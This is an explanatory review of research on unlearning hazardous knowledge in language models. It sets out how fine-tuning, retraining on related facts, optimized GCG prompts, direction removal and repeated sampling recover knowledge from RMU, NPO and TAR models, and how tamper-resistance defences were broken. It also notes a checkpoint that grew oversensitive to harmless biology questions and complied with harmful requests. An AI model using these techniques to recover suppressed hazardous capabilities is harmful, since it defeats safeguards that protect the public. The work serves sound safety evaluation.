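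The reply is consistent with the limits Li and colleagues stated from the start. It also means that a developer can't treat unlearning as finished after the first round. Any later training, including the developer's own updates on harmless data, could restore the knowledge, so the developer would have to repeat the tests each time. Compressed versions would need testing too, because a checkpoint that passes at full precision may fail after rounding.

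Unlearning again after fine-tuning doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone can download the checkpoint and fine-tune it where the developer can't unlearn the result. Needing 50 documents, as in Ataee and Triantafillou's test, is a small obstacle to someone who wants the knowledge, particularly when related public text may work as well.

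## Was the knowledge removed, or only hidden?

Several widely used unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. The best evidence is for RMU and gradient difference (GradDiff) on Llama 3 8B. After retraining on some of the facts they had been trained to forget, the models could again answer questions about other such facts, which could not be inferred from the first group. The evidence for NPO and SimNPO is less direct. Some recovery tests can teach a model the answers, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself prove that the knowledge had survived.

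### Tests that may teach the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, accept that unlearned models often regain accuracy but dispute what this proves. They discuss a result from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model unlearned with RMU on five samples from the retain set. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. This is evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights only if the new training data held no clues to the test answers.

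To check this assumption, Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of the 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about the authors, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. It may have learned how right and wrong options tend to be worded, or it may have got better at multiple choice in general. In an unlearned model, either improvement would look like recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues treat the training and test questions as about different people, which is true only if all ten questions about each author were in the same set.

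Prompts can also carry information. Enhanced GCG is an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens which, placed before a question, gets an unlearned model to answer it. Łucki and colleagues optimized 100-token strings on fewer than ten questions and reached nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information this would take. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about

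1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string therefore has room for all the answers the model got right, but it didn't necessarily contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so any information about the other answers had to come from the models involved. These included the original model, because the attack favours strings that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. Answers could in principle leak into the string that way, but the search would have to extract hundreds of them using fewer than ten questions.

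In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it had memorized the questions, then used this copy and seven of the questions to optimize a string. Placing the string before the test questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an optimized prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have helped a small model handle the multiple-choice format. Repeating the search with a copy not trained on the test would distinguish these explanations. Either way, the 14-point gain did not come from recovering unlearned knowledge, because the original model had not undergone unlearning.

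### The way of asking changes the result

Feng and colleagues' second objection is that results depend on how the evaluator asks. A multiple-choice test can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, as WMDP normally does, or the probabilities of the answers themselves. For an answer a with |a| tokens, the second method computes

text score = (1/|a|) × log P(a given the question)

and takes the answer with the highest score. After fine-tuning, unlearned models recovered most of their original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when Feng and colleagues scored the letters. When they scored the text, the models recovered much less, especially after NPO. Enhanced GCG showed a similar split, with 53.9% accuracy on letters but only 26.3% on written answers. Written answers have no 25% floor, so these two percentages are not directly comparable, but the attack had improved the written answers only a little.

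The format of the training data also affects relearning. Feng and colleagues unlearned WMDP-Bio with NPO on multiple-choice questions and with RMU on full papers. They then fine-tuned both models on retain-set material in each format. Relearning generally took fewer samples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An outside tester who doesn't know which format the developer used could therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

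They found the sharpest disagreement with the adversarial compression ratio, which measures memorization:

compression ratio = length of a text ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it

If a ten-token prompt can make a model produce a 40-token passage, the ratio of passage to prompt is 4, which suggests that the model had memorized the passage. Feng and colleagues applied this idea to the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU and NPO versions, searching for a short addition to each of 100 questions per WMDP subject that would produce the right answer. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods reduced the success rate slightly. When the right answer had to be more likely than every other token in the vocabulary, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate, but NPO tended to raise it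 above the original model's. NPO is very unlikely to have taught the model biology, so this measure probably also depends on how easily a prompt can steer a model.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles. Tests should inject as little new information as possible, and they should cover the ways people will use the model. In practice, they want researchers to:

- set and publish a limit on how much information an attack may inject,
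- report results for several answer formats side by side,
- treat unlearning as a failure if a memorization test still finds the text.

They used few methods and only academic benchmarks, and claim only to have shown that the flaws exist. The two objections also have different consequences. Injected information can make a successful method look like a failure. But if results differ between formats, a model that reveals a fact in any fair format still has it. For example, Krishnan and colleagues' GPT-2 models stopped answering questions about people but still completed their biographies.

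### Retraining on some facts and testing others

An earlier study by Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, largely avoids the injection problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer to a question. The method has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

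where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

Nobody can directly compute how much of the unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack that Xiao and colleagues later adopted. Deeb and Roger unlearn both parts, T and V, of a set of independent facts, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. If knowing the facts in T does not help in guessing those in V, correct answers on V must come from information still in the weights. Retraining on T works because it reverses a general suppression of the facts that unlearning had imposed on both parts.

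They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the twentieth century | Real facts that the model learned in its original training |
| MMLU | General knowledge, sorted into ten categories with little overlap | Whole subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP without skill questions or questions that share a fact | Closest to the real purpose of unlearning |
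| Random Birthdays | Random names and years of birth, taught by fine-tuning | Facts that are certain to be independent |

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff and one that trains the model on statements of wrong answers. They used ordinary text for unlearning, then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They chose settings that reduced accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, and they report similar results with other models.

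RMU and GradDiff lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. For all three methods, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts close to its original level. Deeb and Roger summarize this with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Every recovery rate was above 88%. The original model gets the same retraining, so the ratio accounts for any benefit from practising multiple choice. But the recovery rate differs from the recovered fraction. If the original scores 70% with or without retraining, and the unlearned model rises from 30% to 62%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%, while the recovered fraction is 32/40, or 80%. A model that had lost all the knowledge and was guessing at 25% would still have a recovery rate of 36%.

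Xiao and colleagues later ran RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, and their results partly agree with this. After relearning, accuracy was 94% of its original level for event dates and 95% for cybersecurity, but only 78% for biology. These percentages are roughly equivalent to the recovery rate.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether the retain loss prevented RMU from removing the dates. They gradually weakened that loss, which makes unlearning stronger. Even when accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, retraining restored much of the model's accuracy on the held-out dates. So RMU could badly damage a model's general ability and still leave supposedly forgotten facts in its weights.

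The random birthdays are the best answer to Feng and colleagues' first objection because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, which Deeb and Roger checked. The other datasets offer less certainty because there is no version of Llama that never learned their facts. The second objection still applies, since all the tests used multiple choice. High accuracy on V is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but low accuracy could just mean the attack was too weak.

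### Removing a single direction

RMU pushes the activations of all hazardous text towards the same random vector, which suggests a more direct test. If the later layers still contain the knowledge, removing that vector's influence should let the model use it again. Arditi and Chughtai tried this on Zephyr-7B in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on LessWrong. They ran the original and unlearned models on hazardous prompts and took the average difference between their activations at the last token. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives an estimate û of the direction that RMU adds. They then removed it from every activation h:

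h′ = h − (h · û) × û

Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU as flooding the model with "junk" on hazardous text. Removing only the component of the activations along the direction û brought back much of the forgotten knowledge, but not all of it.

The intervention is unlikely to have added new information, because it involves no further training and applies the same direction to every question. Comparing the two models requires the original, so someone with only the unlearned checkpoint couldn't run this test. But the result complements Deeb and Roger's as evidence of what the weights contain, because the two tests rely on different assumptions.

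Deeb and Roger note that probes, which are simple classifiers that look for an answer in a model's activations, do poorly on RMU models although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. If the junk that RMU adds to the activations enters at an early layer, the later layers may never work out the answer, so a probe would find nothing even though the weights that could work it out are still there.

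Another LessWrong post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested several unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One experiment examined whether unlearning and refusal share a mechanism, but it ran properly on only one checkpoint, made with an RMU variant called ILU-RMU. No knowledge returned, and the post concludes that the two mechanisms are probably separate in that model. This is weak evidence of removal because it covers only one checkpoint and one way knowledge might be hidden.

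### Inside the cybersecurity checkpoints

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic (one in its Fellows Program), reported on a much larger group of models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They examined public checkpoints that other researchers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge.

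They looked at the neurons in each model's feed-forward blocks. A neuron's contribution is

contribution = activation × fixed vector

and the model adds it to the running total that passes from layer to layer. The text determines how large the activation is, while the vector stays the same. Comparing a neuron before and after unlearning can therefore show what started to interfere with the model's answers.

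The detailed figures come from press accounts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the study tested 23 checkpoints on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Scores on the usual measure, which letter the model chooses as its answer, had fallen towards chance, while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

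Random ranking would put the correct text first about a quarter of the time. A model that doesn't know the subject may do somewhat better, because the wording of an answer can make it look plausible. Feng and colleagues had found that recovery could look smaller when measured by scoring the text than by scoring the letters. Here, scoring the text revealed knowledge that scoring the letters had not, so neither method is always the safer choice.

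Infobae describes two ways the checkpoints hid their answers. The methods that scored best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but remained weak on other text. These neurons added noise that disrupted the model's calculation of the answer. This fits Huu-Tien and colleagues' earlier comparison of RMU to a backdoor.

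Models unlearned with gradient ascent (GA), NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to resist fine-tuning) instead seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger in TAR models. That would explain why the damage spread to text outside cybersecurity, and it fits the huge rise in perplexity on harmless text that Ataee and Triantafillou measured after NPO.

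Shone and Dunlap tested these explanations by restoring some of the models' neurons to their earlier state. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, according to 凤凰网, and in several models restoring a few dozen made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, according to Infobae.

The restored neurons had more likely been blocking knowledge stored elsewhere than storing all the recovered facts themselves. In a companion study, deleting a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Facts may share neurons to some extent, but a few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to a large number of unrelated questions.

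The researchers also removed a single direction, much as Arditi and Chughtai had done with RMU. 凤凰网 gives results for K-FADE and CUT, presumably the CUT that preceded RMU. The correct text ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions before the intervention and 72% to 84% after it. If these are the same questions as in the main result, the models started below the halfway mark and would not have counted among the 14, so that figure would undercount the checkpoints that kept their knowledge.

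These results cover only multiple-choice questions in one subject, and a model that ranks an answer first can't necessarily help someone carry out an attack. The neuron count doesn't identify the checkpoints' base models, because Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the parent of Zephyr, both have 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. The figures also don't cover larger models.

*Erase or Hide?*, from a separate line of work, similarly reports that widely used methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress the target knowledge without erasing it. The paper proposes a training penalty to prevent this, so its findings also support its own new method.

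### Changing only the prompt or the sampling

Some tests change only the prompt, without editing the model's weights or activations. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight unlearning methods on three model families this way. It made simple changes to WMDP questions, and also examined the models' raw output scores and trained probes on their activations. One method, ELM, was vulnerable to some prompts, including ones with filler text in Hindi. RMU and TAR held up, and the paper describes their removal of knowledge as robust.

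RMU did not remove all of the knowledge. Held-out facts returned on Llama 3 8B, and removing one direction restored much of the knowledge in Zephyr-7B. When simple prompts failed to recover knowledge, they must only have failed to get past the disruption. Success with a simple prompt is stronger evidence than failure. Filler text in another language, for example, contains no biology, so any correct answers it brings back were almost certainly available from the weights.

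Microsoft researchers and colleagues at UMass reported a similar weakness in November 2026. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues explain that a model can appear to have forgotten something in standard tests but still reveal it in response to changed questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Because that is the highest rate, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would succeed.

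Sampling can reveal knowledge even when the prompt stays the same. Standard tests often record only the model's most likely answer, whereas chatbots usually choose each word at random according to its probability. If a single attempt produces the forgotten answer with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing the answer, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing it at least once. Unlearning can therefore look complete after a single attempt even though repeated attempts could still recover the answer.

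Repeated sampling also produces lucky guesses. If a question asks for a continent, almost any model will name the right one within 20 varied answers. Some of the answers Qian and colleagues recovered this way may therefore have been guesses. Running the same test on a model that never learned the facts would show how many. The same comparison would help with any test that counts the best of several attempts.

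### The same answers from different weights

Even perfect scores on such tests wouldn't prove removal, because two models can give the same answers and differ in what their weights contain. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* discusses an experiment that shows this. Through distillation, two student models learned to imitate the outputs of a teacher, called the oracle, that lacked the capability in question. One student started from weights that already encoded the capability and the other from random weights.

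Both students ended up with the same outputs as the oracle. The researchers then trained all three models on the missing capability. The oracle and the student that had started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate, while the other student learned it fast. Both students would have passed a test of outputs, but only the one that had started from random weights lacked the underlying knowledge.

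This design also addresses a weakness that Deeb and Roger see in ordinary relearning tests. How quickly knowledge returns means little unless we know how quickly a model would learn it for the first time, and for most large models nobody has a version that allows that comparison. This design used the oracle and the second student for the comparison.

The post suggests that robust unlearning of a finished model may not be achievable, at least not efficiently. The experiment shows only that training a model to imitate one that lacks the capability leaves hidden structure behind, which other methods might still remove. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap also suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the forget set, and they suggest keeping dangerous information separate during the original training.

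### Which methods and models kept the knowledge

The table lists results that are hard to explain as new learning, including some from earlier sections.

| Method | Model | Evidence of retained knowledge | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Llama 3 8B | Held-out facts returned after retraining on others | Multiple choice only |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | Removing one direction restored much of the knowledge | Some did not return |
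| GradDiff | Llama 3 8B | Held-out facts returned after retraining on others | Multiple choice only |
| GA and SimNPO | GPT-2, up to 210 million weights | Models still completed biographies with forgotten facts | Very small models |
| GA and NPO | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | Compressing the weights restored most lost answers | Counted only questions the unlearned model got wrong |
| CUT and K-FADE | Cybersecurity checkpoints | Removing one direction raised the rank of correct answers | One subject |
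| NPO, SimNPO and TAR | Cybersecurity checkpoints | Answers seemed to form in the middle layers | Depends on how one interprets the activations |

The evidence that knowledge was hidden rather than removed is strongest for RMU, since two very different interventions recovered knowledge from two model families. The evidence for GradDiff on Llama 3 8B is equally direct. For NPO, Qian and colleagues' compression results cover the most model sizes, and the neuron study suggests how the knowledge might be suppressed.

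None of these interventions was tried on the RMU versions of Yi-34B or Mixtral, so direct evidence is missing for some of the best-known successes. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing in their CUT models, but probes also do poorly on RMU models that still have the knowledge. Retraining the released Yi and Mixtral checkpoints on independent facts would be a much better test.

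## Did methods built to resist relearning hold up when others tested them?

TAR, the method with the most detailed outside test, held up only in part. Its inventors reported that a Llama 3 model still scored close to random guessing on tests of hazardous knowledge after most fine-tuning attacks. An outside group then repeated three of those attacks with different random seeds and brought biology accuracy back above 60%. For sharpness-aware unlearning, the main results come from its inventors. The developers of the models that withstood the most fine-tuning had kept the hazardous text out of the original training instead of using unlearning to remove it.

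### How TAR prepares for an attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) for models whose weights anyone can download (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). They assume an attacker who can fine-tune the model however they like but has only enough computing power for about 500 training steps. TAR is not designed to stop jailbreak prompts.

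TAR works in two stages. The first, Random Mapping, resembles RMU but gives each token its own random direction instead of pushing all hazardous text towards the same one. This stage alone was no more durable than other methods. It lowered biology accuracy to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to an average of 61.6%.

The second stage trains the model against simulated attackers. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps and checks at several points how well the attack is going. It then returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would work less well. Working out exactly how each original weight affected the outcome of 64 training steps would cost too much, so TAR measures the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. The training minimizes

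TAR loss = λ₁ × average tamper loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ × retain loss

Tamirisa and colleagues first used a tamper loss that rewarded the model for predicting hazardous text badly after an attack. The model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. The researchers therefore rewarded entropy instead, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so this objective cannot grow without limit, as the loss can under gradient ascent.

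Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares TAR with RMU by percent accuracy on WMDP. The post-attack figures are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for the other subjects.

| Subject | Before unlearning | RMU | RMU after attacks | TAR | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
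| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

For biology, the recovered fraction was 0.86 with RMU and 0.17 with TAR. However, TAR reduced general ability much more. It lowered accuracy on the rest of MMLU by 10.6 points on average, and by 12.6 points in the biology model, where RMU lowered it by only 1.5.

Where TAR kept WMDP accuracy low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low, so the attack had often damaged the whole model. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because preserving the model is up to the attacker. That is a reasonable way to judge a defence, but a damaged model's failure to answer is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

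Ordinary users could cause the same damage if their fine-tuning data happen to contain forget-set material. Results were better with harmless data. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a mild test, because its learning rate of 0.000002 was a tenth of the rate used in the attacks that outsiders later repeated.

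TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks its training included. One attack fine-tuned the model first on the retain set and then on hazardous biology. It brought accuracy to 58.7% when training did not include this sequence. After a 64-step version was added to training, the full 500-step attack reached only 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses. It also suggests that an attack developers did not anticipate could succeed.

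### Small changes that broke TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2025) tested the public biology checkpoints in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the kind that TAR is claimed to resist.

Other researchers reran three 1,000-step attacks from the TAR paper five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed. The published accuracies fell within the range of their results, so in a narrow sense the figures replicated. But for each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The TAR paper had reported two of these attacks as complete failures and the third as a partial recovery, to about 45%. An attacker can run the same program five times and keep the best model, so the best run matters more for security than the typical one.

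Qi and colleagues then varied other details:

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| A standard Hugging Face training program instead of TAR's own | Attacks generally succeeded more often and varied less |
| Longer warm-up, then a gradually falling learning rate | Every run largely restored biology accuracy |
| LoRA adapters instead of training all weights | Largely broke the defence, as TAR's inventors had already reported |
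| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | Largely restored biology accuracy |
| Chat format, with the answer taken from the model's written reply | First checkpoint rose from about 25% to over 45%, with no fine-tuning |

TAR's durability may come largely from making the start of fine-tuning unstable, a problem that people who train models know how to handle. When Qi and colleagues plotted the attacks that tended to fail, they saw enormous gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the loss. They suspect that these gradients caused updates so large that they wrecked the model. One of the original attacks already had 30 steps of warm-up, in which the learning rate starts very small and rises step by step. With 100 steps, the first update used only about a hundredth of the full learning rate, and the jump mostly disappeared.

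The retain-set result is harder to explain if the hazardous knowledge had been removed. The developer chose the retain set for content the model was supposed to keep, so training on it should not have retaught the hazardous facts. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information was probably still in the model. Shone and Dunlap later looked inside TAR's cybersecurity checkpoints and found that answers seemed to form and then disappear, which also suggests that the information remained.

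They also object that the first version of the TAR paper summarized its results as an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of those attacks fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. If, for example, 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be under 28%, even though anyone who tried one of those two would succeed.

Multiple-choice scores also didn't reveal some side effects. The second checkpoint no longer leaked answers in chat format, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. When tested on a wider range of tasks than the TAR paper covered, it did notably worse. It also complied with some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

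Qi and colleagues also found weaknesses in RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its inventors had reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code never shuffled the training examples, so repeated runs of the same attack were identical. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, at two of the three learning rates the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

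### How TAR's inventors answered

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept the main findings and trace them to two faults. The first was that a set of instructions they had used as retain text contained a good deal of forget-set material, which they say caused the leak in chat format. They cleaned the set and trained new models with the same settings, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the leak was gone.

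The second fault was in a data-loading software component, which replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting this, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times and found the same variability as the outside group. They maintain that TAR consistently resists nearly all of their attacks for 500 steps. Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps, whereas the claim in the revised paper is hundreds of steps.

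The two groups disagree less than it may seem, because Qi and colleagues ran their attacks for 1,000 steps and their seed results do not contradict a claim about 500. However, the revised figures average three seeds per attack, so they are still weak evidence about an attacker's best run. The weakness to LoRA also remains, and LoRA is among the most common and least resource-intensive ways to fine-tune a model. The revised paper acknowledges that robustness varies for such attacks and for unfamiliar learning rates.

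TAR did make many attacks require more training. Ataee and Triantafillou needed only about 65 small updates to reverse RMU on a similar Llama model, while TAR often survived several hundred larger ones. But it has a poor reputation among other researchers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute. They note that Che and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

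### Sharpness-aware unlearning

An approach that takes less compute is to look for weights where small changes do not undo the forgetting. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) first used NPO to lower Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology score. One pass over only 20 to 60 forget-set samples could reverse the effect, and the model again wrote harmful answers.

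Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models perform better on new data. Ordinary unlearning minimizes the forget loss at the current weights. SAM minimizes the worst forget loss within a small distance ρ of them:

SAM loss = highest forget loss within distance ρ + λ × retain loss

Finding the true worst point would be slow, so SAM estimates it. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the loss rises fastest in the direction of g, and the estimated worst point is

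nearby weights = current weights + ρ × g ÷ ‖g‖

Each update therefore has an extra step. The program first moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, towards less forgetting, and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the weights it started from. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimizing

forget loss + ρ × ‖g‖

so SAM penalizes places where the forget loss is steep. Suppose that two unlearned models are each at the bottom of a valley, and that relearning moves one weight by 0.1. If the loss in the first model rises with 100 times the square of the distance, it goes up by 1. If it rises with the square alone, as in a flatter valley, it goes up by only 0.01, and the attacker has to push much further to get the same effect.

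Like TAR, SAM trains the model against a simulated attacker, but this attacker takes a single small step instead of 64. That requires far less compute, but it prepares the model only for changes up to size ρ, and longer fine-tuning can exceed that. The derivation also assumes that the attacker's objective is the exact opposite of the forget loss, which isn't true of someone who fine-tunes on related public text.

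Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently made unlearning more resistant to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and that it also helped against jailbreaks. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging weights from different points in training, helped too. This makes it more plausible that the benefit comes from a flatter loss rather than from some peculiarity of SAM.

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* found NPO's robust variants and their relatives fairly resistant to fine-tuning on forget data, but Chongyu Fan also led that study, so it is not an outside test. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adapts SAM to models that process both images and text, so it doesn't check the original results.

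### ILU and CIR

Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) targets a different kind of later training, fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to the forget set. It adds a penalty during unlearning so that the forgetting depends less on what the model learns afterwards. The LessWrong post that examined an ILU checkpoint recovered no knowledge from it, but the experiment tested for a link with refusal, not resistance to fine-tuning.

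Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025, tries to make each unlearning update more specific to the unwanted facts. Before computing the update, it removes directions in the model's internal signals that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that forgetting lasted longer when they kept the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. This gives the idea some indirect support, but they tested their own version of it, so the result does not replicate CIR.

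### RNA and TRIAGE measured different things

Huu-Tien and colleagues' random noise augmentation (RNA) adds a little noise on retain text during unlearning, so that a stray word from the forget set is less likely to disrupt the answer to a harmless question. RNA is known for this kind of robustness, not for resistance to relearning.

Huu-Tien and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. The correct answer was still there, so the change should hardly affect a sound model's accuracy. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy was lower than the original model's, in relative terms, by 19.0% after RMU, 30.2% after Adaptive RMU and 50.9% after NPO with a KL term. RNA recovered about 34%, 82% and 61% of the lost accuracy, respectively. Ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores stayed about the same, and scores on eight other tests mostly moved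 by less than a point.

The mathematical support for RNA is weaker than these measurements. Huu-Tien and colleagues estimate the probability that RNA cancels the effect of a forget word as

probability ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + G))

Here η is the size of the disturbance from the forget word, ν is the size of RNA's noise, and G measures how much more sensitive the model's loss becomes when the word is present. If the disturbance and the noise are equally large and G is 1, the probability is about 35%. More noise raises the probability, but never above one half, so saying the guarantee holds "with high probability" overstates it. In practice, too much noise lowered accuracy again.

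Ataee and Triantafillou tested eight RNA variants with TRIAGE and found that the variants did not materially alter the main trends, either inside the models or in their answers. TRIAGE measures changes on forget, adjacent and generic text, but does not include unrelated questions with a forget word planted in them. It therefore did not test the main improvement that Huu-Tien and colleagues had reported, and the result is not a failed replication. RNA is supposed to leave ordinary forgetting and utility unchanged, so the lack of change there is roughly what Huu-Tien and colleagues would expect.

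Huu-Tien and colleagues say that RNA does not erase knowledge. It makes a hidden trigger less disruptive in ordinary use. That could be useful in a chatbot, but it gives no reason to expect the model to resist an attacker who can retrain it.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of the training data instead of trying to remove it from the model afterward. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from the WMDP biology papers. More than 90% of the documents passed without further checks. The stronger version of the filter discarded the rest. The weaker version also used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less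 than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas they write that attackers can consistently undo existing safeguards for finished models within several hundred steps. The attack also used about 150 times as many updates as the one that reversed RMU in Ataee and Triantafillou's test, though the models and batch sizes differed. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP biology, so the result may differ for models that learn much more.

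The comparison used circuit breaking rather than RMU or NPO. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles activations on hazardous text, and it was tested with and without extra training against disturbances inside the network. Before any attack, it did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse when the model had to rate answers without seeing the list of options. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no biology knowledge. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge that the filtered models don't have.

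A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

GRAM, which Anthropic and AE Studio presented in 2026, also acts during pretraining, but it puts selected knowledge into modules that a developer can remove later. Neither approach can be applied to a model that has already been trained, since both require the developer to decide what is dangerous before training begins. The filtering results come from O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filter, but they have released their models and code, so other groups can attack the filtered models without training new ones.
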